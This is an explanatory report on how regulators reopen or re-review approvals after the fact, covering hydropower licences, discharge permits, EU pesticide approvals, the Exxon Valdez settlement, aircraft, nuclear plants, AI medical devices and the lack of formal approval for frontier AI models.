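The subject of a licence article limits what FERC can do under it. In 2009, Butte County in California asked FERC to make the state's water department pay $12.7 million a year for policing and lost taxes at the Oroville dam. The department's licence required it to obey FERC's rules for protecting life, health and property. FERC decided that this requirement did not let it order payments to a county, and the department had not agreed to pay. FERC added that anyone seeking to reopen a licence must show that its terms no longer suit current conditions. The county had instead filed a complaint, which requires proof that the licence holder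 is breaking the existing terms.

### The Platte River decisions

The Central Nebraska Public Power and Irrigation District (Central) and the Nebraska Public Power District (NPPD) had held licences for linked hydropower projects on the Platte River since 1941. Whooping cranes and other threatened birds used the river downstream. The licences expired in the summer of 1987, before FERC had decided whether to renew them. When this happens, the law requires FERC to issue yearly licences on the old terms until it decides.

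A conservation trust asked FERC to consider adding protective conditions to the yearly licences. FERC first replied that it had no power to do so, although NPPD's licence contained a reopener, and then that it had too little information to choose suitable conditions. In *Platte River Whooping Crane Critical Habitat Maintenance Trust v. FERC*, a federal appeals court ruling, Wald (1989) called the refusal an abuse of discretion. The trust had asked FERC to collect the missing information, so FERC could not use the lack of it as a reason to refuse. FERC could have dismissed an unsupported request, but it had known of the possible harm to the cranes for almost a decade.

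FERC then held an eight-month inquiry. In 1990 it ordered NPPD to keep the river's flow between a minimum and a maximum at certain times of year and to provide eight nesting sites. This was the first time FERC had put conservation restrictions on a yearly licence, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *FERC Attempts to Protect Platte River*.

FERC could not give Central the same order because Central's original licence had no reopener, and Central refused to cooperate. Central owned the reservoir that stored most of the water for both projects, so NPPD could not meet the minimum flows alone, and FERC suspended them. The maximum flows stayed in force, but NPPD said it would never release anything close to them. In practice, FERC's order mainly secured the nesting sites.

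The trust went back to court, arguing that because FERC could take Central's licence away in some circumstances, it must also have the smaller power to add conditions. Silberman (1992), writing for the same appeals court in *Platte River Whooping Crane Critical Habitat Maintenance Trust v. FERC*, rejected that argument. He also rejected an argument based on the Endangered Species Act, because the Act requires agencies to use their existing powers and does not give them new ones. He accepted that the rule gives companies a reason to delay relicensing, since they keep their old terms in the meantime, but he found FERC's reading of the law reasonable.

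By then Central had agreed to target flows weaker than FERC had wanted. A company without a reopener in its licence may still accept changes, but it can bargain over them.

The same rule affects other environmental laws. The Hydropower Reform Coalition's *California Trout v. FERC* (2005) summarises a 2002 decision about a dam that belonged to the utility Edison. Campaigners wanted FERC to require a new water quality certificate before issuing a yearly licence. The court refused, noting that Edison's original licence had no reopener for new conditions.

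### Leaving a decision for later

A reservation can also postpone a decision that nobody can yet make sensibly. When FERC relicensed the Otter Rapids and DuBay dams on the Wisconsin River, the Department of the Interior saw no need for fishways, the structures that let fish pass a dam, but thought they might be needed later. A state agency was also interested in bringing back lake sturgeon. FERC therefore reserved the power to make the companies build any fishway that Interior might prescribe.

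The companies objected that they could not meaningfully consent to a structure whose design, date and cost were unknown. They also pointed out that Interior, not FERC, would decide whether a fishway was necessary, and that nobody would have to weigh its cost against the value of the dam. Cudahy (1994), in *Wisconsin Public Service Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, rejected the challenge. Without the reservation, FERC would have had to either order fishways that might prove useless or give up the chance of restoring fish runs.

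The court followed *California v. FPC* (1965), in which FERC's predecessor had fixed river flows for the first twenty years of a fifty-year licence and reserved the right to set them afterwards. The court also relied heavily on FERC's promise to hold a hearing before ordering a fishway, but did not decide the scope of that hearing.

### How often FERC uses these powers

There does not seem to be an official count of how often FERC has used its reservation articles against a company's wishes, but the court cases suggest that it is reluctant to do so. In the 2000s the Hoopa Valley Tribe asked for new flow conditions to protect trout in the Klamath River, which runs through its land. The power company PacifiCorp's 50-year licence there had expired in 2006, and it had operated on yearly licences since, according to the D.C. Circuit (2010), the appeals court that heard the case.

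PacifiCorp's licence did have a reopener, but PacifiCorp (2010) argued that the tribe first had to show that the harm to the river had increased. FindLaw's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2010) reports that FERC refused the tribe's request because it found no "unanticipated, serious impacts", and that the court upheld the decision. Under that test, serious harm that FERC expected when it issued the licence may not be enough to reopen it. This suits a company that planned around the original terms, but it leaves the river with any damage that was accepted decades earlier.

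FERC has also left a request unanswered for more than six years. In 1997 environmental groups asked it to consult the federal fisheries agency about FERC's continuing authority over dams that affected threatened fish in the Snake River basin. Henderson (2004) wrote the appeals court's opinion on the unanswered petition. The court gave FERC 45 days to respond, according to the blog The Westerner (2004). It did not tell FERC what the response should be.

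These cases probably make FERC look less active than it is, because nobody sues when a company agrees to a change. Even so, relicensing gives FERC a much broader opportunity to impose new terms. FERC relicensed 121 projects between 2010 and 2022 and issued 68 orders ending licences, according to Department of Energy figures cited in *Removing Obstacles to Dam Removal* (Smith, Amos and colleagues, 2024).

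### Five-year discharge permits

A shorter term reduces the need for reopeners. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge pollution into American rivers, and the permit can last at most five years. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in the term, the average wait until renewal is two and a half years under a five-year permit and 25 years under a 50-year licence.

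The Environmental Protection Agency's regulations also list the causes for which the permitting authority may modify a permit earlier. The main ones are:

- *Altered operations.* The company has made material and substantial changes to the site since it received the permit, and these justify different conditions.
- *New information.* The authority has learned something that was not available when it issued the permit and that would have justified different conditions at the time.
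- *New rules.* The standards behind a condition have changed. For most such changes, the authority can modify the permit early only if the company asks within 90 days of the official notice.

Suppose a metal works may discharge 10 kilograms of zinc a day. If it adds a production line in year two, the authority can reopen the zinc limit because operations have changed. If operations stay the same but a new study finds that zinc is more harmful than previously known, the authority can reopen the limit because of the new information. If the government changes the zinc standard, the limit normally stays the same until renewal unless the company requests a change. The company will probably do so if the standard is loosened, but it has no reason to request a stricter limit. For certain toxic pollutants, though, the authority must update the permit to match a new standard.

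The authority can also change a permit to correct a technical mistake, such as an error in calculating a limit. It can revoke the permit if the company failed to disclose relevant facts in its application. Otherwise, companies would benefit from hiding unfavourable facts until they had a permit.

Anyone with an interest may request a modification in writing, with reasons. The authority can refuse with a short explanation and without a hearing. If it agrees, it publishes a draft and normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment. Only the conditions it proposes to modify are open to change, and the existing permit stays in force meanwhile. A dispute over the metal works' zinc limit therefore does not put its limits on other pollutants at risk.

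A permit can continue past its five-year term if the company applies for renewal on time and the authority has not decided by the expiry date. An authority with a backlog may thus leave old limits in place for years, as FERC does with yearly licences.

### Pesticide approvals reviewable at any time

Under the European Union's Regulation 1107/2009, the European Commission normally approves an active substance, the ingredient that makes a pesticide work, for up to ten years at first and can renew the approval for up to fifteen. Article 21 lets the Commission review the approval at any time, and it must take into account a member state's request for a review.

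The Commission starts a review if new scientific or technical knowledge suggests that the substance no longer meets the approval criteria. It informs the member states, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the producer, and gives the producer time to comment. It may also ask EFSA for an opinion, which is due within three months. The Commission can withdraw or change the approval only if it concludes that the substance no longer meets the criteria.

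In 2013 the Commission used this power to restrict three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides often applied to seeds, after EFSA identified risks to bees. Their makers, Bayer and Syngenta, challenged the decision. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the Commission had to prove that the substances no longer met the approval criteria, but could do so by showing that later developments had invalidated the original conclusion. The court upheld the restrictions and rejected Syngenta's claim for compensation. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

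On the same day in 2018, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not compared the effects of acting with those of doing nothing. BASF, which produced fipronil, won the case even though the Commission can start a review at any time. The Commission's duty to assess the consequences of its actions may protect a producer more than a fixed review date would.

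If the Commission withdraws an approval, producers have no right to keep selling until the original expiry date. Member states can allow up to six months for sales of existing stocks and up to another year for their use. If there is an immediate concern for health or the environment, products must leave the market at once.

### Harm that nobody expected

New information is the hardest of these grounds to define, because the parties must later prove what people knew when they set the terms. A clause covering new information was tested under the 1991 settlement of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989. Exxon agreed to pay the United States and Alaska $900 million over ten years to settle their civil claims for damage to natural resources. The governments gave up further claims of that kind, except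 those the clause allowed.

The settlement included a "reopener for unknown injury". From September 2002 to September 2006, the governments could demand up to another $100 million for restoration projects. Each project had to address a substantial loss or decline in a population, habitat or species caused by the spill, and its cost could not be grossly disproportionate to its benefits. The governments also had to show that their officials could not reasonably have known of or anticipated the injury in 1991 from any information they had or could reasonably have obtained. They had to give Exxon detailed plans 90 days before demanding payment.

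The governments sent their plans in June 2006 and demanded about $92 million on 31 August, a day before the period ended. They wanted to speed up the breakdown of oil that had remained beneath some beaches for much longer than expected. Exxon disputed the claim, and the governments commissioned more studies instead of going to court. The studies found that sea otters and harlequin ducks, two species at the centre of the claim, had recovered. The governments withdrew the demand in October 2015, and Exxon paid nothing under the clause.

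The clause arguably worked, because it gave the governments time to discover late damage and the evidence did not justify more money. But they took seventeen years to make a claim and another nine to abandon it, and the foreseeability test was severe. Scientists had studied the spill intensively before the settlement, and Exxon could use any early warning in their work as evidence that the governments should have anticipated the injury. A government that investigates thoroughly before it settles therefore weakens its own reopener, although it does not benefit from avoiding investigation, because the test also counts information it could reasonably have obtained.

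A simpler test would have been whether the damage exceeded a stated estimate, for example whether oil remained on more than a given length of shoreline in 2002. The governments could have proved that with a survey, without arguing about what anyone foresaw in 1991. But Exxon would then have carried the risk of ordinary forecasting errors, and would probably have wanted to pay less at the start.

Superfund, the US law on cleaning up contaminated land, has a similar exception. When the government promises not to sue a company over future clean-up costs, it must normally keep the right to sue over conditions that were unknown when it certified the work complete. It does not also have to prove that nobody could have anticipated those conditions.

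The Wisconsin fishway reservation deals with a different kind of uncertainty, because Interior knew that it might want fishways but not when or where. An authority in that position can name the subject and reserve a power over it, so it does not have to prove later that the need was unforeseen. The discharge permit rule falls between the two approaches, since the authority must show that the information was unavailable but need not have named the subject in advance.

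### Do reserved powers make a licence worthless?

The Wisconsin companies complained about cost. FERC's staff had estimated that power from Otter Rapids was only about $1,000 a year cheaper than the alternatives, so a $100,000 fishway would cancel a century of savings. The companies argued that nobody could decide rationally whether to accept such a licence. The court called the issue "certainly not an inconsequential" one, but replied that DuBay seemed much more profitable, that the law guarantees no one a profit, and that companies already accept other unknowns, such as the river's future flow.

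That reply is only partly convincing, because a company can estimate river flow from past records, and a dry year doesn't depend on a decision by officials. Whether a reserved power deters investment depends on how likely the authority is to use it and how large a change it can order.

Suppose a company can spend $50 million on a dam that will earn $4 million a year, after running costs, over a thirty-year licence. At a 6% discount rate, the earnings have a present value of $55.1 million, so the company gains $5.1 million. If FERC orders changes in year ten that reduce the remaining earnings by 5%, the company loses $1.3 million in present value and still gains $3.8 million.

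An order in year ten to build a $30 million fishway would cost $16.8 million in today's money and turn the gain into a loss of $11.7 million. The company will still invest if it thinks the chance of such an order is below about 30%. The hold-up problem arises again here because, once the dam exists, the company would pay for the fishway to keep twenty more years of earnings, which are worth $45.9 million at that point.

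Limits on scope, notice and proof reduce this danger. A narrow scope stops an authority from using a fish clause to raise money for a county. Notice and a hearing give the company a chance to propose something cheaper, and requiring evidence makes an arbitrary order less likely to survive in court. None of these sets a maximum cost. The standard articles come closer by requiring changes to be "reasonable" or "economically sound", but a fishway prescription has no such limit, and Kay and Cohen note that FERC cannot change or reject one. The companies' argument therefore had some merit for a marginal dam like Otter Rapids.

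A cap addresses this more directly. Exxon knew in 1991 that the reopener could cost at most $100 million. At a 6% discount rate, $100 million paid in 2006 was worth about $42 million in 1991. Congress has also limited what FERC can charge companies that generate power at government dams. Under *Title 16* of the U.S. Code, FERC can readjust the charge after twenty years and then at intervals of at least ten, after notice and a hearing. The charge cannot exceed 0.1 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 40 million kilowatt-hours a year, 0.15 cents for the next 40 million and 0.2 cents beyond that. A plant that generates 100 million kilowatt-hours would pay at most $140,000 a year, so its owner can plan for the worst case.

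A cap could prevent an authority from ordering a remedy worth far more than the limit, for example when a dam threatens a species with extinction. The authority can avoid this by capping only the company's share of the cost and letting public funds cover the rest, or by keeping a separate power to end the licence in extreme cases.

The Klamath dams suggest that an owner can face more risk when a licence ends than from a reopener during its term. The Hoopa Valley Tribe failed to win interim conditions, but FERC's draft terms for a new licence required fish passage. PacifiCorp concluded that it would operate at a loss under those terms and began settlement talks. Four of its dams had been removed by October 2024, eighteen years after the old licence expired.

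## When does a change to an approved product require a new review?

A regulator may reopen a factory's discharge permit when the factory changes, for example by adding a production line. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical software raise the same issue more often because their makers and operators keep altering them. Requiring full approval for every new part would lead manufacturers to put off improvements, but never requiring it for changes would let them win approval for one product and end up selling another.

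American regulators handle changes to approved products differently in each industry. The aviation regulator decides how serious a change is, nuclear operators mostly decide for themselves, and the medical device regulator can approve a list of changes in advance.

### The changed product rule for aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, by issuing a type certificate, before airlines can fly the plane. The manufacturer may then build that design for decades while safety standards become stricter. If a manufacturer received a certificate in 1990 and wants to sell a longer version in 2026, the FAA has to decide which year's standards the longer version must meet.

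The changed product rule appears in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. By default, the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change cover both the change and the areas it affects. The manufacturer may use an older version of a standard if the FAA finds that:

- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect that part of the aircraft; or
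- meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The older version generally cannot predate the one in the original certificate. If the FAA finds the longer fuselage significant, the manufacturer must normally meet the 2026 standards for the fuselage and for other parts that the extra length and weight affect, such as the brakes. The weather radar can stay on the 1990 standards.

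The FAA judges whether a change is significant by considering it together with all earlier relevant design changes and the related revisions to the standards. In principle, this prevents a manufacturer from avoiding newer standards by dividing a large redesign into small steps. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, for example by replacing a metal wing with a composite one. It is also automatically significant if it invalidates an assumption behind the original certification, for example by letting the aircraft fly higher than the original analysis covered.

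If a design feature is so unusual that the current standards don't deal with it properly, the FAA writes special conditions for it. An application to change an airliner expires after five years. A manufacturer that needs longer must reapply or accept a later application date, so it cannot keep old standards indefinitely by applying early. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer must get a new type certificate if the FAA finds that a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation.

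The FAA adopted the present approach because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). The rule had required the "changed product" to comply, but in 2012 the FAA narrowed the wording to cover only the change and the areas it affects. The FAA explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that the purpose had always been to evaluate the change and its effect, without certifying the whole aircraft again.

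### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of reviewing an aircraft change by change. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. Airlines liked this because pilots who already flew the 737 would need little retraining. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

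The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The crews lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

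Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. The software could at first move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew about this, but that key certification engineers said they did not. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator without reproducing the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The tests therefore could not show how crews would cope with all the warnings at once.

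An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification in 2019. It found that Boeing's documents had not described MCAS as a complete function, and that separate groups at the FAA had received information about it in fragments. The panel recommended revising the changed product rule so that the FAA would evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft.

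A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. A new certificate would have required a modern cockpit alerting system, which might have helped the pilots identify the fault. The FAA had let Boeing keep an older system because it accepted that meeting the newer standard would be impractical. But reviewers of a new certificate could still have relied on the same mistaken assessment of MCAS.

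Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act gave the FAA two years to begin revising the process for amended certificates, including a requirement to evaluate changes from a whole-aircraft perspective. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from approving airliners without a modern alerting system. Congress later exempted two more versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

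As of August 2026, the changed product rule still covered only the change and the areas it affects, and included no whole-aircraft test. Reviewers can therefore miss a danger that arises from several acceptable changes acting together, unless they look for it.

### Changes a nuclear operator may make alone

Nuclear operators have much more freedom to classify their own changes. An American operator may alter its plant or procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first if the change passes the tests in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. These tests compare the change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand accidents. The operator must keep this report up to date.

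The operator needs approval before making a change that alters the technical specifications, the operating requirements that form part of its licence. It also needs approval if the change meets any of eight criteria, which fall into five groups:

- It makes an accident, or a failure of important safety equipment, more than minimally more likely.
- It makes the consequences of either more than minimally worse.
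- It creates the possibility of a new type of accident, or of an equipment failure with a different result.
- It exceeds or alters a design limit for one of the barriers that hold radioactive material in.
- It departs from the method of calculation that the safety report used.

Suppose an operator wants to replace two backup pumps. If the new pumps are as reliable as the old ones and fail in the same ways, the operator can install them and record its reasons. If the new pumps share software that could stop both at once, and the safety report assumed that only one would fail, the operator needs approval first. It needs approval even if such a failure is very unlikely, because losing both pumps would have a different result from losing one.

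The criterion on calculation methods stops an operator from making a change look harmless by analysing it with a more favourable method. The operator can change part of the method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It can also switch to another method that the NRC has approved for that use.

The NRC checks these decisions afterwards. The operator must write an evaluation explaining why each change did not need approval, report its changes at least every two years, and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. A mistaken classification could therefore go unnoticed for some time, but the written record would make it hard for the operator to deny.

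### How small changes add up

In the late 1990s the NRC's staff and the industry agreed that an increase in the consequences of an accident would count as "minimal" if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit. An advisory committee wrote to the NRC in 1999 that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification. It also raised the issue of how to manage incremental changes.

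To see why, suppose that an accident would expose someone at the edge of the site to 50 millisieverts of radiation, and that the limit is 250. The gap is 200, so the operator may make a change that raises the dose by 20, to 70. The gap is now 180, so another change may add 18 and bring the dose to 88. After n changes of the largest permitted size, the dose is:

250 − 200 × 0.9^n

Ten such changes would raise the dose to about 180 millisieverts, more than three times the original figure, although no single change would be more than minimal. The staff's measure also included a lower guideline value for some accidents. With a guideline of 100 millisieverts, the operator would already need approval for the third full-size change.

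The dose can keep rising because the nuclear rule uses a rolling baseline, which means the regulator measures each change against the plant as already modified. The safety report includes every change made so far, even those made since its last published update. Under a fixed baseline, the regulator would measure each change against the plant as the NRC first approved it, so the whole series could add only 20 millisieverts without approval.

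A rolling baseline still has advantages. It describes the plant as it is now, which matters when an engineer has to judge whether a new pump will work with a valve replaced five years earlier. With a fixed baseline, the operator would have to send every later change to the NRC, however trivial, once the allowance was used up.

### When the nuclear regulator wants a change

The NRC can also require a change that the operator does not want, which it calls backfitting. The NRC's 1990 *Backfitting Guidelines* describe backfitting as an inherent part of regulation but require a formal review beforehand. This power is broader than most of the licence reopeners that FERC uses for dams, because it does not depend on a clause reserving the subject. However, the NRC must usually justify the cost.

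Under the eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC may normally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the change would substantially increase safety or security and the increase justifies the cost. Suppose an upgrade would cost $30 million and halve a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100,000 at a plant with twenty years left to run. If the accident would cause $100 billion of damage, the upgrade would prevent an average of $500,000 of damage a year, or $10 million in total. On these figures alone, the NRC could not justify the upgrade. If it cost only $6 million, the NRC would still have to show that the increase in safety was substantial.

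The NRC does not have to pass these tests when it brings a plant into line with existing rules or the operator's written commitments, when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or when it redefines what level of protection is adequate. If the $30 million upgrade were necessary for adequate protection, the NRC would have to require it whatever it cost. It could consider cost only when choosing between ways to achieve that protection. In an emergency, the NRC can act at once and document its reasons later.

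These limits give operators the regulatory commitment that investors in a 40-year plant want. The drawback is that the regulator must justify each requirement separately before it can make an old plant move closer to modern standards.

### Ten-yearly safety reviews

Many other countries require the operator to reassess the whole plant at regular intervals. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a periodic safety review about every ten years, and a 2014 EU directive requires one at least that often. The operator compares the plant with current standards, examines ageing equipment and the lessons of accidents elsewhere, and proposes improvements. The regulator then decides what the operator must do to keep the plant running. In 2021, for example, France's regulator set conditions for 32 of the country's older reactors to operate beyond forty years.

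The plant normally keeps running during the review, so a review date differs from a licence's expiry date. The fixed date still matters because reviewers then examine a long series of small changes together.

The United States has not adopted these reviews. The NRC argues that its continuous oversight already achieves the same result. It stations inspectors at every operating plant, requires operators to keep their safety reports current and issues new requirements when it learns of a problem. When it renews a licence for another twenty years, it concentrates on ageing and environmental effects because it considers its everyday regulation sufficient for the rest.

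Continuous oversight can respond faster than a review held once a decade. But much of it checks whether a plant meets its existing licence terms, while a periodic review also asks whether those terms are still good enough. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, an NRC task force recommended that operators reconfirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The NRC chose instead to have its own staff track new information about natural hazards. That costs operators less, but it relies on the staff to notice when an old estimate has become wrong and then to justify a backfit.

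### Approving changes in advance

Software changes faster than aircraft or power stations, particularly when it uses artificial intelligence that the manufacturer can retrain on new data. The manufacturer of an AI-based medical device must ordinarily make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

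The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

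The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test with a pass mark set in advance. Suitable changes include retraining on more data from the same kind of patient, or making the software work with another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The plan also has to specify how often updates will happen, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

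One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without greatly lowering its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the approved version has a sensitivity of 90% and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points.

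1. The manufacturer collects data and retrains the software as the plan describes.
2. It tests the new version on patients whose data it did not use in training. False alarms must fall significantly, and the test must show with reasonable confidence that sensitivity is still above 88%.
3. If the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. It records the change in its own files and makes no new submission.
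4. If the new version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

Whether a new version passes step 2 depends partly on the size of the test. Suppose the version detects 89.4% of the emergencies in the test. If the test included 1,000 emergencies, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 87.8%, so the version fails. If it included 4,000, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 88.6%, so the version passes.

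The FDA's example compares an updated device's sensitivity with the original's. The table shows what difference this makes over three updates, each tested on 4,000 emergencies. The right-hand column shows the results if each update instead had to come within two points of the previous version.

| Update | Measured sensitivity | Plausible minimum | Compared with the original (minimum 88%) | Compared with the previous version |
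|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 88.6% | Passes | Passes (minimum 88.0%) |
| 2 | 88.9% | 88.1% | Passes | Passes (minimum 87.4%) |
| 3 | 88.3% | 87.5% | Fails | Passes (minimum 86.9%) |

Under the fixed baseline, the manufacturer cannot release the third update, although that update is only 0.6 points worse than the second. The manufacturer can keep selling the second version while it improves the software or prepares a new submission.

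The FDA also considers what happens if retraining produces an ability that nobody planned. In its example, the retrained software detects instability as well as before but can now also predict it, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. Because the plan did not include prediction or a way of testing it, the manufacturer must make a new submission. The example does not cover a manufacturer that releases the software without advertising the new ability. Doctors might still discover the ability and rely on it, though nobody had tested it.

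A manufacturer that makes a listed change but departs from the agreed method will usually need a new submission too. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software but has to check the results against a different standard from the one in its plan. Because the standard is different, the manufacturer needs new authorisation even though the change was on the list. Releasing such a change without authorisation could make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself will also generally require a new submission.

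A separate rule prevents small changes from accumulating across products. Many devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

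Regulators elsewhere are considering similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reported that an international forum of device regulators had completed a document on introducing them. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general as a priority.

### Choosing a baseline and someone to apply it

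A fixed baseline prevents gradual decline below the original standard, but it can allow a sudden loss of later improvements. Suppose one update raises the alarm software's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, and the next lowers it to 90% again. The second update passes a comparison with the original device, but a hospital that relied on the better version would now miss 100 of every 1,000 emergencies instead of 50. A regulator can prevent this by requiring each new version to pass a comparison with both the original and the version in use.

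Aircraft certification depends more on judgement. The FAA has to consider earlier changes when it assesses whether a new one is significant, but the rule does not specify how much weight to give them. A numerical limit would be more predictable, but it works only if the regulator knows in advance what to measure. No limit on sensitivity or radiation dose would have revealed the problem with MCAS, which arose from how software, a sensor and the pilots' reactions combined.

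The table compares the three regimes.

| | Aircraft | Nuclear plants | Medical devices with a change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change | The FAA, after the manufacturer applies | The operator, and the NRC checks later | The manufacturer, using a plan the FDA has authorised |
| Baseline | The certified design and its earlier changes | The safety report, including changes made so far | The version authorised with the plan |
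| Are small changes added up? | Yes, as a matter of judgement | Generally not, although fixed limits still apply | Yes, if the plan's tests use the original version |
| Use during a review | Existing aircraft keep flying, but the new version waits | The plant runs without the change | The current version stays in use, but the new one waits |

A company that classifies its own changes saves time and usually knows the product better than the regulator does, but it also saves money by calling a change minor. The nuclear rule counters this incentive with written criteria and permanent records. The device plan leaves the manufacturer less to decide because the FDA has already approved the tests and the pass marks. Having the regulator classify changes doesn't remove the problem, because the regulator may still depend on the company to describe what it changed, as the FAA depended on Boeing with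 the MAX.

Under all three regimes, the approved product can stay in use while the proposed change waits for review. This is reasonable when the change is an improvement, but it offers no protection if a change already in service turns out to be dangerous, so the regulator needs a separate power to stop the product. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, with new instructions for pilots, and grounded it in the United States three days after the second. It lifted the order in November 2020, twenty months later. Software changes can be quicker to reverse, and the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider in advance when they would return devices to a previous version.

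## Do frontier AI models need approval today, and what happens when they change?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a frontier AI model. A company that changes such a model therefore usually has no existing regulatory approval to start from, unlike a company that changes an airliner or a medical device.

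People still speak of governments "approving" models, and the word can mean several things. Formal permission is an authority's decision that the law requires before release, like a type certificate for an aircraft. Informal clearance means that officials examined a model before release and raised no objection, although the developer did not have to ask them. A developer's sign-off is its decision, under its own safety rules, that a model is fit to release.

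China comes closest to requiring formal permission. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If the registered details change, the company must update them within ten working days. In the West, nearly all frontier models are released on the developer's own sign-off, sometimes with informal clearance as well.

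The effect of a re-review trigger depends on who approved the model. An authority that granted permission can withdraw it when the product changes, but if the company approved its own model, a trigger may only oblige the company to reconsider its decision.

### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made government review mandatory.

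The signed executive order makes government review of frontier AI models voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that officials had until 1 August to design a framework for developers who want to take part. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

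Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 September and agrees to the full 30 days. Government testers have the model until 1 October, when the first outside partners receive it. The order gives the testers no power to stop the release if they find something alarming. The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

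Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may still be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The article also notes that an earlier plan allowed 90 days for the review. Critics object to the government's role in choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this role could turn early access into a weapon.

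The administration has not published the framework it drew up in August, so outsiders do not know whether it covers updates to models already on sale. The order appears to have been written for new models, because the 30 days run up to the first release to partners. An update that replaces an existing model overnight for millions of users has no such release. The tests concern cyberattacks, so an update that made a model much better at designing pathogens would not necessarily make it a covered model.

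The government has stronger powers under other laws. In 2026 a federal export control directive took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for 18 or 19 days, depending on the account. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and complying with them does not certify that a product is safe. But a company whose model is kept off the market until officials are satisfied is in much the same position as one that needs a permit.

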